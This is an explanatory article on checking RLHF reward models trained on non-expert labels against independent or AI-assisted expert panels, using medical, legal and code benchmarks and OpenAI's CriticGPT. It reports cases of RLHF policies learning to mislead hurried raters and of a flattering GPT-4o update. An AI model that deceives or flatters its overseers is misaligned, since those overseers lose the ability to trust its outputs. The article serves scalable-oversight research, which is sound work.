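# Auditing reward models trained on non-expert labels against domain experts

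## What a reward model is and how experts can check one

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number representing how good the answer is. Developers train it on human judgments, usually many choices between two answers to the same question. They then use its scores to train a second model, the policy, which writes the answers that users see. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers can also skip training the policy and use the scores to pick the best of several drafts.

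Most people who supply the judgments are not experts in the answer's subject, and those who are may not have time to verify what they read. To measure how much this matters, an auditor collects new judgments from domain experts such as doctors, lawyers or programmers, keeps them out of the reward model's training, and counts how often the model's scores put the answers in the same order as the experts did.

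### From two answers to a score

In an invented example, a user asks a chat assistant, "I take lithium for bipolar disorder. Can I use ibuprofen for a headache?" The policy produces two answers. Answer A is friendly and well organized. It gives the usual dose, recommends taking the tablets with food, and tells the user to stop after a few days. Answer B is shorter. It warns that ibuprofen can raise the level of lithium in the blood, sometimes to a toxic level, and suggests taking paracetamol instead and talking to the prescriber. This interaction is real, so A leaves out the most important fact. But a rater with no medical training finds both answers plausible and picks A because it seems more thorough.

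That choice enters the training data as a pair, with A marked "chosen" and B marked "rejected". Some interfaces let raters say how much better one answer is, though, as Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, points out, almost everyone reduces these grades to chosen and rejected before training. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects the pairs to scores:

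P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score the reward model gives to answer A. Suppose it first gives A 0.2 and B 0.5. The difference is −0.3, which the formula converts to a 43% chance that a rater prefers A. Training makes the choices in the data more probable under the model, which raises r(A) and lowers r(B). When the scores reach 1.4 and 0.2, the difference is 1.2 and the probability is 77%.

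If 77 of every 100 non-experts prefer answers like A to answers like B, A's score settles about 1.2 above B's, because ln(0.77/0.23) is about 1.2. If doctors had labelled the same pair and only 10 in 100 had picked A, the best-fitting difference would be ln(0.10/0.90), or about −2.2, and B would score higher. The difference between two scores is therefore an estimate of how some population of raters would vote, and whether ibuprofen is safe with lithium affects that difference only through what those raters know.

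Only the difference between the two scores affects the probability, so adding 5 to both leaves it unchanged. A doctor can therefore check the model by choosing between answers A and B, but not by judging whether 1.4 is the right score for A.

### What is wanted, what raters approve and what the model scores

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) names three quantities that apply to this example. R* is what the developers want from an answer, such as correctness. R-human is the approval of the people who rate answers, typically under time pressure. R-train is the score the reward model computes, which stands in for R-human because having people rate answers at every training step is impractical. For the lithium question, R* is higher for B, R-human is higher for A, and R-train is higher for A by 1.2.

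Flaws in the labels carry over to the reward model and then to the policy. Hurried raters overlook subtle errors and tend to approve answers that are assertive or long. A reward model fitted to their choices learns the same biases, and may add mistakes of its own on answers unlike any in its data. The policy then trains on the reward model's scores. Wen and colleagues found that this can raise human approval with little change in correctness.

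Wen and colleagues say that researchers typically establish R* by asking experts, often several of them, with no time limit. The experts' judgments are only an estimate of R* and can be wrong, since a panel of doctors can share an outdated belief. A safer name for these judgments is therefore a "reference standard", which means whatever the auditor scores the reward model against, whether or not it is correct.

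Developers routinely test reward models by setting aside some of the labelled pairs and checking whether the model predicts the labels. If non-experts supplied the labels, this test measures agreement with non-experts, even where they are wrong. Suppose non-experts and doctors would make the same choice on 800 of 1,000 pairs and opposite choices on the other 200. On a test with non-expert labels, a reward model that copies the non-experts perfectly scores 100%, while one that copies the doctors perfectly scores 80%. The worse model therefore ranks first, and the 200 errors it shares with the non-experts count as correct answers. A larger test set only measures agreement with non-experts more precisely. Having three non-experts vote on each pair removes careless mistakes, but not mistakes that come from a fact none of them knows.

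Something similar happened in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and before the release it tested the update on a small group of users, with the same clicks among the measures. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but the good results from users persuaded the company to launch. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, also notes that the testers sensed a problem. After the launch, users complained of flattery and OpenAI withdrew the update. The parallel is loose, because spotting flattery takes no medical training and OpenAI thought that several changes had combined to cause it. Still, users' clicks fed into both the training and the decisive test, and the warning came from the testers rather than from those clicks.

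### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, the best-known design for using experts as an outside check. She was concerned about future models that would be more knowledgeable than anyone available to grade them. Researchers had no such models to experiment on, so she suggested instead using a task at which an existing model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another.

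Her example was medical advice from GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Its training data included more medical research than any one clinician could read, along with plenty of outdated research and uninformed social media posts. A group of people without medical training tries to get the best advice out of it, using any method except consulting a clinician or a medical text. Clinicians take part only at the end, when they judge how well the group did. The hope is that a method that works where experts can confirm it will also deserve some trust where no expert can. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses this design and describes its measure as the gap between a model's performance under non-expert and expert supervision.

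The design is a convincing test because the experts take no part until the end. If their judgments influence the training, a good result no longer shows that the non-experts' method worked. An audit of a reward model also needs to keep the experts' judgments out of training.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a first, simplified experiment with two multiple-choice tasks. MMLU has exam questions on subjects from law to medicine, and QuALITY has questions about stories of some 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little to read the story. The data-labelling company Surge AI supplied ten people, five for each task. They answered 100 questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter assistant from the AI company Anthropic, then a separate 100 questions alone. The model also answered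 by itself under several kinds of prompting.

| Who answered | MMLU, % correct | Timed QuALITY, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Four people alone, vote weighted by confidence | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, after five solved examples | 61.9 | not run |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at step-by-step reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
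| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the assistant scored much higher than either they or the assistant did alone, but well below the expert estimates. The averages exclude one participant per task, whose unaided score (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY) was too high to consider them a typical non-expert. The researchers also showed participants the right answer after each question, which real overseers would not have. The assistant's help raised confidence more than accuracy. On MMLU, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, but when the group's vote had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

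Bowman and colleagues used the answer keys instead of experts, which they acknowledge relaxes Cotra's design. Answer keys can be wrong too. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) later estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) doubt that the participants were overseeing the model at all. They reanalyzed the MMLU data and found that assisted participants did worse when the conversation ran past a single exchange. This would be consistent with participants relying on their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepting the model's answer, though harder questions may also lead to longer conversations. In their own study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right 75% of the time.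 Participants went from 55% correct before the chat to 71% after it, which is below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model.

### When the object of the check is a reward model

Both experiments tested people who answered questions with an unreliable assistant, and neither tested a reward model. Bowman and colleagues did use a reward model, but only to select the best of the 20 attempts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) comes closer to testing one, since it measures whether debate between models helps a weaker judge produce better reward labels, rather than better answers.

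The non-experts who label data for a reward model finish their work before the audit begins, so they cannot cross-examine an assistant or change their method. The auditor has to find out which of their errors the model has kept, using the scores it gives to answers. Unlike exam questions, pairs of free-form answers have no key until experts compare them, and the result depends on which pairs the experts get. A model might do well on pairs where one answer is plainly bad and fail on pairs like the lithium one. Mistakes also have wider effects. A participant's mistake affects one question, whereas a reward model that wrongly prefers an answer will push the policy towards that kind of answer for every user. Finally, an audit measures agreement with experts on a fixed set of answers, while the developer cares about the policy that comes out of training, which is why Lambert calls the accuracy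 of reward models "a proxy for a proxy".

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a large check of this kind in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They had language models propose hypotheses from recent preprints and asked the preprints' authors to rate them; 6,749 scientists replied. They paired hypotheses rated by the same scientist, so that differences in strictness between raters would not affect the comparisons, and held out 5,000 pairs. A reward model got a pair right if it gave the higher score to the hypothesis that the scientist had rated higher. Of the top three models available on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, the best agreed with the scientists on 53% of pairs for feasibility, 55% for probability of being true and 49% for novelty, where guessing gives 50%. A Bradley-Terry model that they trained on other ratings from biologists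 reached 62%, 67% and 69%.

The comparison somewhat favors the second model, which had learned from ratings of this kind, while the general-purpose models gave a single overall score for all three qualities. The scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own. Still, a high rank on a general leaderboard appears to be a poor predictor of agreement with specialists, and the same seems to hold outside science. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) found that general-purpose reward models underperform on legal preferences. In medicine, *Med-RewardBench* (2025) tests reward models on pairs of answers to questions about medical images and gives physicians guidelines for evaluating the answers.

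All of this requires choosing whose judgments to use as the reference standard. One view is that the standard should be a panel of qualified practitioners who judge the answers independently and without AI help. Another is that experts miss errors too, so they should judge with AI assistance, such as the code critiques written by OpenAI's CriticGPT model. A third is that often no single standard exists, because qualified people disagree. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), 25 physicians each chose between two options in 50 cases, and in 24 of those cases no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option.

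## The case for independent expert panels as the reference standard

In the lithium example, the raters and the reward model both ranked Answer A higher, although it left out the interaction. Only a reader who knows the subject can catch an error that they share.

This is why the audit uses an expert panel, and why the panel's members must meet three conditions. They must be able to verify the answers. They must not have seen the labels that trained the model, because knowing how users voted could bias their judgments the same way. They must also work without AI help, because an assistant may have been trained on labels from similar raters and could steer the experts back to Answer A.

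The experts don't have to be infallible. If a panel makes occasional mistakes unrelated to the model's errors, measured agreement drops a little, but most of the model's errors still show up as disagreements. The audit misses any errors the panel shares with the model, because they count as agreement. A slightly less accurate panel can therefore be a better reference than a more accurate one that has been reading the model's output.

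### Running the audit

A developer who trained a reward model on the votes of ordinary chatbot users may want to know how far to trust it on medical questions. The auditor first needs questions the model has not trained on. These should exclude near-copies of training examples as well as exact copies, because either can reveal the answer. When *LegalRewardBench* trained its own reward models, it also removed training examples that closely resembled the test questions. The choice of questions affects the result too. *Med-RewardBench* kept only questions that fewer than three of five small models could answer, so its scores measure performance on hard questions rather than typical patient questions.

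For each question, the auditor takes two answers, preferably written by the policy that the reward model will train, and puts them in random order. The experts don't see which models wrote the answers, how users voted, or what scores the reward model gave. Some cues in the text are harder to hide. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, deleted the comments from most of their test code, noting that comments written by a language model can make faulty code "sound right". Fluent prose can't be removed from a medical answer in this way, and the guideline for Med-RewardBench asks doctors to ignore length and writing style.

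Each expert then judges alone, which is harder to arrange than it sounds. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, eight physicians re-tagged 50 cases without seeing the original tags or each other's. They agreed with one another 59% of the time and with the original tags 70% of the time. But the same physicians had helped to write or approve the benchmark, which may partly explain why they agreed more with the original tags. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), pairs of physicians marked the errors in 1,000 pieces of medical reasoning without seeing each other's work. Their agreement was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). However, both physicians in a pair had seen the same error labels proposed by a system, and any label a physician accepted counted as that physician's judgment. Some of their agreement with each other may therefore be agreement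 with the system.

With an odd number of experts per pair, the auditor can use the majority's choice as the reference. The auditor should also record how the vote split, because disagreement among experts limits the agreement any model can reach. A pair counts as an agreement if the reward model scores the majority's choice higher than the other answer. A measured agreement of 62% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points on 1,000 pairs and nearly 7 on 200 pairs.

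### Three agreement rates

A figure of 62% does not tell the developer what went wrong. The labels may have been bad, or the model may have learned good labels badly. To tell these apart, the auditor needs three rates, all measured on the same pairs:

- non-expert with expert, which measures how good the labels are;
- reward model with non-expert, which measures how closely the model reproduces them;
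- reward model with expert, which is what the developer wants to know.

Suppose that non-experts match the panel on 70 of 100 pairs, and that the model matches the non-experts on 80. Suppose also that the errors are independent, meaning that the model departs from the non-experts equally often whether they are right or wrong (taking the panel as right). The pairs then divide like this:

| | Model sides with non-experts | Model departs from non-experts | Total |
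|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts match the panel | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Non-experts differ from the panel | 24 | 6 | 30 |

The model matches the panel on the 56 pairs where both agree with the label, and on the 6 pairs where the model disagrees with a wrong label, since each pair has only two possible answers. Its total agreement with the panel is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.62, or 62%.

Independence is only an assumption, though, and the first two rates leave a lot of room. If all 20 of the model's departures correct a non-expert error, it matches the panel on 90 pairs. If all 20 spoil a label that was right, it matches on 50. This is why the auditor has to measure the third rate instead of inferring it. With all three in hand, simple arithmetic gives the share of pairs on which non-experts and model make the same error:

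shared errors = (1 + model with non-expert − non-expert with expert − model with expert) / 2

In the example this is (1 + 0.80 − 0.70 − 0.62) / 2 = 0.24, the 24 pairs in the table.

Researchers have published some of these rates, but on different pairs. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians independently relabel pairs of answers to 7,034 medical questions from public preference datasets, mostly labelled by ordinary users. The physicians matched the original labels on 60–64% of pairs. They were unanimous on 55.2% and split two to one on the rest, so any two of them agreed about 70% of the time on average. The users therefore agreed with a physician only 6 to 10 points less often than a second physician would have, and much of what looks like lay error is disagreement that doctors also have with each other.

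For the second rate, *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models with the votes of users on an arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers. On 376 general prompts, a proprietary model matched 74.2% of the votes and a public one 59.6%. Even combined with the rate at which users match physicians, such figures only loosely limit how often a model matches physicians. If users match physicians on 62% of pairs and a model matches users on 74.2%, the model could match physicians on anywhere from 36% to 88% of pairs, or about 56% if the two kinds of agreement are independent. This range assumes that both rates come from the same pairs, users and topics, but all three differ.

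### Why a model can outdo its labellers

Labels that are right 70% of the time can produce a very good or a mediocre reward model, depending on the kind of errors they contain.

Suppose first that the raters are knowledgeable but careless, and each has a 30% chance of picking the worse answer on any pair. Across many similar pairs, 70% of votes go to the better answer. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a score difference of ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85, in the better answer's favor. With enough data, the model ranks the better answer first on every pair, so it agrees with an accurate panel 100% of the time and with the raters' labels 70% of the time.

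Now suppose that the raters are careful, but on 30% of pairs they all choose the wrong response because they lack the same fact. A model trained on their labels cannot distinguish these pairs from the others. If it learns the labels perfectly, it agrees with the raters on 100% of pairs and with the panel on 70%. More labels would improve only the first model, but a test on non-expert labels would again rank the worse model, in this case the second, higher.

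Real labels contain both kinds of error, but the random kind can do little harm. *REALM* (2026) describes a training method that estimates each crowd worker's reliability while training the model. On WikiAttack, a dataset of personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions, half of the workers matched the correct label barely more often than chance. The model still reached 93.5% accuracy, compared with 96.3% for one trained on the correct labels. This was a classification task, not reward modelling, and the method depends on some workers being right where others are wrong. People can recognize an insult without special training, but if no worker had known about lithium and ibuprofen, the method would have had no reliable worker to give more weight to.

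*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, and that only the highest-quality annotations can improve them further. If so, the case for an expert panel is stronger, because when a model disagrees with a non-expert, auditors can no longer assume that the model is wrong.

### Benchmarks in medicine and law

Specialist benchmarks, which score ready-made models against labels from a particular field, are the nearest existing thing to an expert audit. They vary a lot in how closely they follow the panel design.

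*Med-RewardBench* follows the expert-panel approach most closely. It has 1,026 questions about medical images, each with two model-written answers. Three general practitioners with four to five years of experience chose the better answer on six criteria, including accuracy, relevance and overall quality. They may not have been able to verify everything they judged, since the images cover 13 organ systems and include retinal angiograms, which eye specialists normally read. (*Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) did better here, recruiting experts in each of 30 college subjects at $250 an hour.) The check on the doctors' consistency is also weak. The paper reports that at least two doctors agreed on every answer in 84 uncertain cases, but this is guaranteed when three doctors choose between two options.

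The researchers tested 32 models that accept images, prompting each to act as an LLM judge and compare the two answers directly. OpenAI's o1 matched the doctors most often, at 68.9%. Qwen2-VL-72B reached 65.3%, GPT-4o 52.1%, and five models built for medicine between 51% and 58%, where guessing gives 50%. These models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones. The detailed results also need some caution, because LLaVA-Med and MiniCPM-V2-6 have identical scores, to two decimal places, on all six criteria for abdominal images. More importantly for an audit, none of the 32 was a reward model trained on human preferences. The researchers also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, raising its score from 52.2% to 57.5% with one method and 54.9% with another, but it learned from a larger model's answers rather than people's choices.

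In law, the labels depend much more on reference answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) distinguishes tests on questions with known true answers from tests of preference, and *LegalRewardBench* mixes the two. Its 1,331 pairs of Chinese legal answers cover tasks from reciting statutes to drafting indictments, and every question came with a reference answer. Annotators with legal training used that answer to write a grading rubric. The researchers then scored candidate answers with fixed rules or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and paired answers whose scores clearly differed. Five master's students in law checked the pairs, and the researchers kept only those where the student agreed with the automatic label.

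Dropping pairs when the student disagreed with Gemini is a problem for using the benchmark as an audit. If Gemini preferred a polished answer with a legal mistake and the student objected, the benchmark lost the kind of pair an audit should find. On writing tasks, the students also read Gemini's reasoning before they judged. In a double-blind check on 5% of the pairs, annotators agreed on 96% of writing pairs but only 65% of analysis pairs. The sample is small, but if the checkers had read the same reasoning, this may explain part of the difference.

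General language models acting as judges scored highest, led by Claude Opus 4.7 at 86.9%. Models trained as reward models scored between 62.6% and 78.3%. Showing Claude the reference answer raised its score to 91.8%, as one would expect when the labels derive from reference answers. The researchers also trained reward models on 39,000 legal pairs that GPT-5.2 had scored. Qwen3-8B, which scored 75.7% when prompted to judge, fell to 73.0% after Bradley-Terry training on these pairs, while the older Qwen2.5-7B rose from 65.8% to 72.6%.

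*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used legal experts at a different stage, to help define what makes a good answer under three headings: style, element (the right parties, facts, statutes and decision) and chain (sound reasoning from facts to conclusion). Rules and an LLM judge then applied these definitions to produce preference pairs, and the researchers trained a family of reward models, LexRM, on the pairs. No expert panel judged the results. The style test checked whether a model preferred an authentic judicial text to a generated one, on 1,000 pairs. In the other two tests, each model picked one of five candidate answers. The element picks were compared with answer keys on 3,000 questions, and GPT-4o graded the chain picks on 1,000 cases.

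| How the answer was chosen | Style, % correct | Element, average score | Chain, overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, or average of the five candidates | 50.0 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Rules and LLM judge | 79.0 | 60.3 | 47.8 |
| LexRM trained for that heading | 81.8 | 66.3 | 50.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 68.0 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 52.5 | 57.6 | 49.8 |

LexRM beat the rules and the judge that had produced its training labels in all three tests, so a model can improve on its labeller. Cai and colleagues suggest that it learned to separate answers that scored the same under the rubrics. Its advantage over the better Skywork model, a general-purpose reward model, is much less convincing. LexRM led by 3 points on style and by almost nothing on chain, and it lost on element. Answer keys and GPT-4o cannot show whether practising lawyers would prefer the answers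 LexRM picks.

### Code, where a test can overrule the panel

Programmers can check code by running it, but medicine and law mostly lack such a check. Liu and colleagues did this in CodePrefBench, a set of 1,364 pairs of programs. They used tests to determine which program was correct in 660 pairs, processor instruction counts to determine which was more efficient in 352, and a security analyzer to determine which was safer in 207. Only the remaining 145 pairs rest on people's preferences. Three developers compared each candidate pair, and the researchers kept those on which the developers' choices did not conflict.

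Eighteen developers also judged the pairs that already had an objective answer, which amounts to an audit of the experts. They were reasonably qualified (two-thirds had computer science degrees, and nearly all had more than two years' experience). Three of them together spent an average of 23.4 minutes on each task, but they still left between 15.1% and 40.3% of the tasks unsolved. The developers tended to be more accurate than models on correctness but less accurate on efficiency and security. None of them reported low confidence on any of these three criteria.

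This counts against the panel view, because the developers worked independently and had not seen the labels, yet their majority was often wrong and their confidence did not indicate when. It seems fair to reply that most of them were general programmers and that judging security takes a security specialist. But that makes the first condition much stricter, since the panel must then be expert in the specific property it is judging. Where a program can settle the matter, the auditor should run the program and keep the panel for questions such as readability.

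*BigCodeArena* (2025) scores reward models for code against 4,700 human votes, with and without the output of the running programs. The votes come from an arena rather than a recruited panel, so the scores measure how often a model agrees with users.

### Following one model from its labels to the panel

A direct test of the panel view would train a reward model on non-expert labels and then audit it against experts whose judgments it had never seen. A brief search found no study that does this, though one may exist. *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models on ordinary users' conversations with chatbots, but tested them on standard benchmarks rather than against a panel. Bao and colleagues tested their models against held-out judgments from scientists, but had also trained them on scientists' judgments. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), which appears to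 describe the same experiment, adds that a model for the social sciences matched held-out judgments on 62–67% of pairs. This shows that a model can learn experts' preferences from experts, but not what it would learn from non-experts.

Benchmarks of ready-made models cannot show whether non-expert labels caused a low score, because the models differ in many other ways. On LegalRewardBench, for instance, two 8-billion-parameter reward models from the Skywork V2 series scored 78.1% and 70.9%. They were built on different base models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, which probably explains more of the gap than any difference in who labelled the data. Benchmarks can still show that one model agrees with specialists more often than another on a given set of pairs, and a score near 50% is a good reason not to use a model in that field.

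The pairs that Lyu and colleagues collected would allow a proper test, since each has a user's label and three physicians' labels. A researcher could hold out 1,000 pairs, train one reward model on the users' labels for the remaining 6,000 or so, and train a second from the same base model on the physicians' labels for the same pairs. The researcher would then score both models against the physicians' majority label on the held-out pairs. If the model trained on users' labels did clearly worse, those labels would be the likely cause. If both did equally badly, the likelier causes would be the base model, the small training set or disagreement among the physicians.

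## The case for experts assisted by AI

When Liu and colleagues had 18 developers judge pairs of programs, the majority was often wrong and nobody reported low confidence. OpenAI's scalable oversight team, which studied how people can supervise very capable models, expected this problem to grow. The team's paper *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) predicted that even seasoned experts would soon be unable to assess some answers reliably, and proposed giving reviewers a critic, a second model that points out errors in an answer.

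The argument for using AI assistance to produce training labels applies equally to producing a reference standard. Suppose a reward model prefers the worse program on 300 of 1,000 pairs, and on 100 of these the expert panel overlooks the same bug. The audit finds 200 disagreements and reports 80% agreement, although the model is right on only 70% of pairs. Withholding the model's scores and training labels from the experts doesn't prevent this, because they can miss the bugs on their own. If an AI critic points out 60 of the bugs and the panel confirms them, reported agreement falls to 74%, closer to the true 70%. But agreement would also fall if false criticisms led the panel to reverse correct choices. The case for assistance therefore depends on whether experts can tell true criticisms from false ones.

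### Finding a bug and checking one

One task in McAleese and colleagues' paper asks for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution checks whether the file's full path starts with "/safedir", so it would also open "/safedir-old/passwords". OpenAI's critic model, CriticGPT, quoted the line and flagged that people could exploit it with similarly named directories. A programmer who had missed the flaw could confirm it in a minute by trying such a path. The same critique also listed opening the file in read mode as something that might create vulnerabilities, which is much less convincing.

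Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had already tested whether people benefit from this difference between finding an error and checking one. They asked labelers to find flaws in summaries, with or without eight model-written critiques. Labelers with the critiques found about 50% more flaws. They also rated model-written summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 without help.

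This could mean that labelers believed whatever the model told them. To test this, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record what it was. Labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with assistance and 27% without it, each with a standard error of about 5 points. The people who planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

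That is good evidence that critiques help people find flaws, but the labelers were not experts, and auditors have a different task because they have to judge which of two answers is better. Saunders and colleagues had first tried a comparison task but found it harder to work with.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family, takes a question and an answer and writes comments, each attached to a quoted part of the answer. Training such a model on human ratings runs into the original problem, because a rater who cannot recognize a bug cannot tell which critique correctly identifies it.

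The team had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractors also ran an existing critic on the altered code, and the team asked them to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Each contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from the contractor's own descriptions. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several points, including whether it mentioned the inserted bug, missed other serious problems, or contained trivial complaints or invented bugs, and also rated its overall quality.

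The team trained a reward model on the overall ratings to predict which critiques contractors would rank higher. They then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model would score higher, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that changes a model in repeated small steps.

The last stage is a search, which the team runs each time it wants a critique. It forces the critic to begin by quoting part of the answer, samples four continuations, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then forces a new quotation and repeats the process, producing 28 critiques over four rounds. The winner is the critique with the highest value of

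reward model score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and quotes two passages, while another scores 1.4 and quotes four. With a length bonus of 0.2 for each quoted passage, the totals are 2.4 and 2.2, so the shorter critique ranks higher. Raising the bonus to 0.5 changes the totals to 3.0 and 3.4, and the longer critique ranks higher. A larger bonus therefore favors longer critiques, which identify more real bugs but also contain more false claims. The researchers did not know which balance would most improve human labels.

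CriticGPT depends on a reward model trained on contractors' judgments, which is the kind of model an audit is meant to check. The inserted bugs partly address this problem, because the contractors knew about at least one real error in the code. They agreed with each other more often on whether a critique mentioned the inserted bug than on its other qualities. When they compared critiques of ordinary low-rated code, they often disagreed about which was better. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse, though the team measured this with GPT-4 rather than with people.

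### Reviewers with and without the critic

The reviewers in these experiments came from the pool that labelled data for ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes to write each critique. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks. They were therefore non-experts only in a loose sense, although they sometimes did not know a particular Python library.

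McAleese and colleagues compared their critiques with CriticGPT's on two sets of code. One contained inserted bugs. The other contained naturally occurring bugs that an earlier contractor had already caught. Contractors who did not know who had written the critiques then chose between them, with a description of the known bug to refer to. On the natural bugs, the results were:

| Comparison | First preferred, % | 69% confidence interval |
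|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over unassisted contractor | 62.8 | 60.5–65.1 |
| Contractor with CriticGPT over unassisted contractor | 60.4 | 58.0–62.8 |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7 | 59.6–65.8 |

The intervals are narrow because they cover 69% rather than the usual 95%. A 95% interval for the first result would run from about 58% to 67%, still above half. On the inserted bugs, contractors preferred model critiques more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught substantially more bugs than the paid reviewers did. CriticGPT had trained mostly on such bugs, which may explain part of the larger advantage.

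OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), describes the result in the second row as assisted people outperforming unassisted people 60% of the time. That figure is how often another contractor preferred the assisted people's critiques, and it does not measure how often they judged the code correctly.

Assisted contractors started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in and could keep, edit or delete them. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than the model's. They contributed mainly by removing mistakes. They reported fewer nonexistent bugs and made fewer trivial complaints than the model alone, though more than unassisted contractors. This supports the idea that reviewers can check criticisms they would not have thought of themselves, but some false ones still got through.

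The researchers attribute the contractors' poorer results first to shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. If the first explanation is right, asking experts to write longer reviews would recover some of the missed bugs without any AI. A fair comparison for an audit would give the unassisted panel the same checklist and time as the assisted one.

### Answers already rated "flawless"

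In another experiment, which went beyond code, the team ran CriticGPT, without the search, on a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, they indicated that the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

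The 24% is a share of only the answers that the critic flagged, so it doesn't establish that the critic made reviewers four times as good at finding errors. If the critic flagged 250 of 1,000 answers, reviewers would have marked down 60, or 6% of the total, the same share as in the replication. If it flagged 800, they would have marked down 192, or about 19%.

Flagged answers are more likely to contain errors, so reviewers might have marked down many of them without seeing the critique. A better test would use only flagged answers and show the critique to a random half of the reviewers. If the reviewers who didn't see it marked down 15% of the answers, selection would account for 9 points of the 18-point gap between 6% and 24%, and the critique would account for the other 9.

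A lower rating also doesn't prove that the answer was wrong. The reviewers had just read an argument against it, and no independent expert panel checked their judgments. The paper's claim that CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in "flawless" data depends on those judgments.

*Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human checks on LLM judges, has a similar limitation. Its annotators reviewed only runs in which a judge had flagged an error, because checking the rest would have meant doing the original evaluation themselves. An audit needs both precision (the share of flagged errors that are real) and recall (the share of real errors that the judge flags), but *Counsel* acknowledges that its approach favors precision.

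### Choosing between two programs

In the experiment most like an audit, McAleese and colleagues collected solutions to difficult programming problems and paired ones that passed a set of tests with ones that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working program and could not run the code. Showing them a critique of each program improved their accuracy slightly at best, and the difference was not statistically significant.

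The researchers suspect that unequal effort explains the result, because they sampled ChatGPT many times to get working solutions but gave the critic only one attempt at each program. The critic was also an early version without the search, so a stronger one might do better. Still, this result matters more for an audit than the preference figures do, because the tests had established which choice was right. Finding more bugs helps an expert compare two programs only if those bugs determine which is better. If a critic finds three minor faults in the working program but misses the fatal one in the other, the expert has reason to choose the wrong program, even though all three faults are real.

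McAleese and colleagues also list several limits of their main experiments. The code was short, with no multi-file projects, and they did not investigate bugs spread across many lines. Inserted bugs differ from the mistakes models naturally make. Even with the search, CriticGPT still produced many trivial complaints and reports of nonexistent bugs. The team never trained a policy on assisted labels to see whether its code improved, because running the whole process twice would have been too expensive.

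They also warn that critics may remove some human biases while introducing new ones, and that consistent biases in the labels could make the resulting policy worse. Consistent bias is more dangerous for a panel than occasional carelessness, because a majority vote doesn't help when every expert believes the same false criticism. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabel answers after reading about problems that a model hallucinated, and *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people who viewed AI more favorably corrected fewer of its errors.

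### Later work on helping human raters

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeats the case for showing critiques to raters and suggests having AI criticize any critiques that are hard to check.

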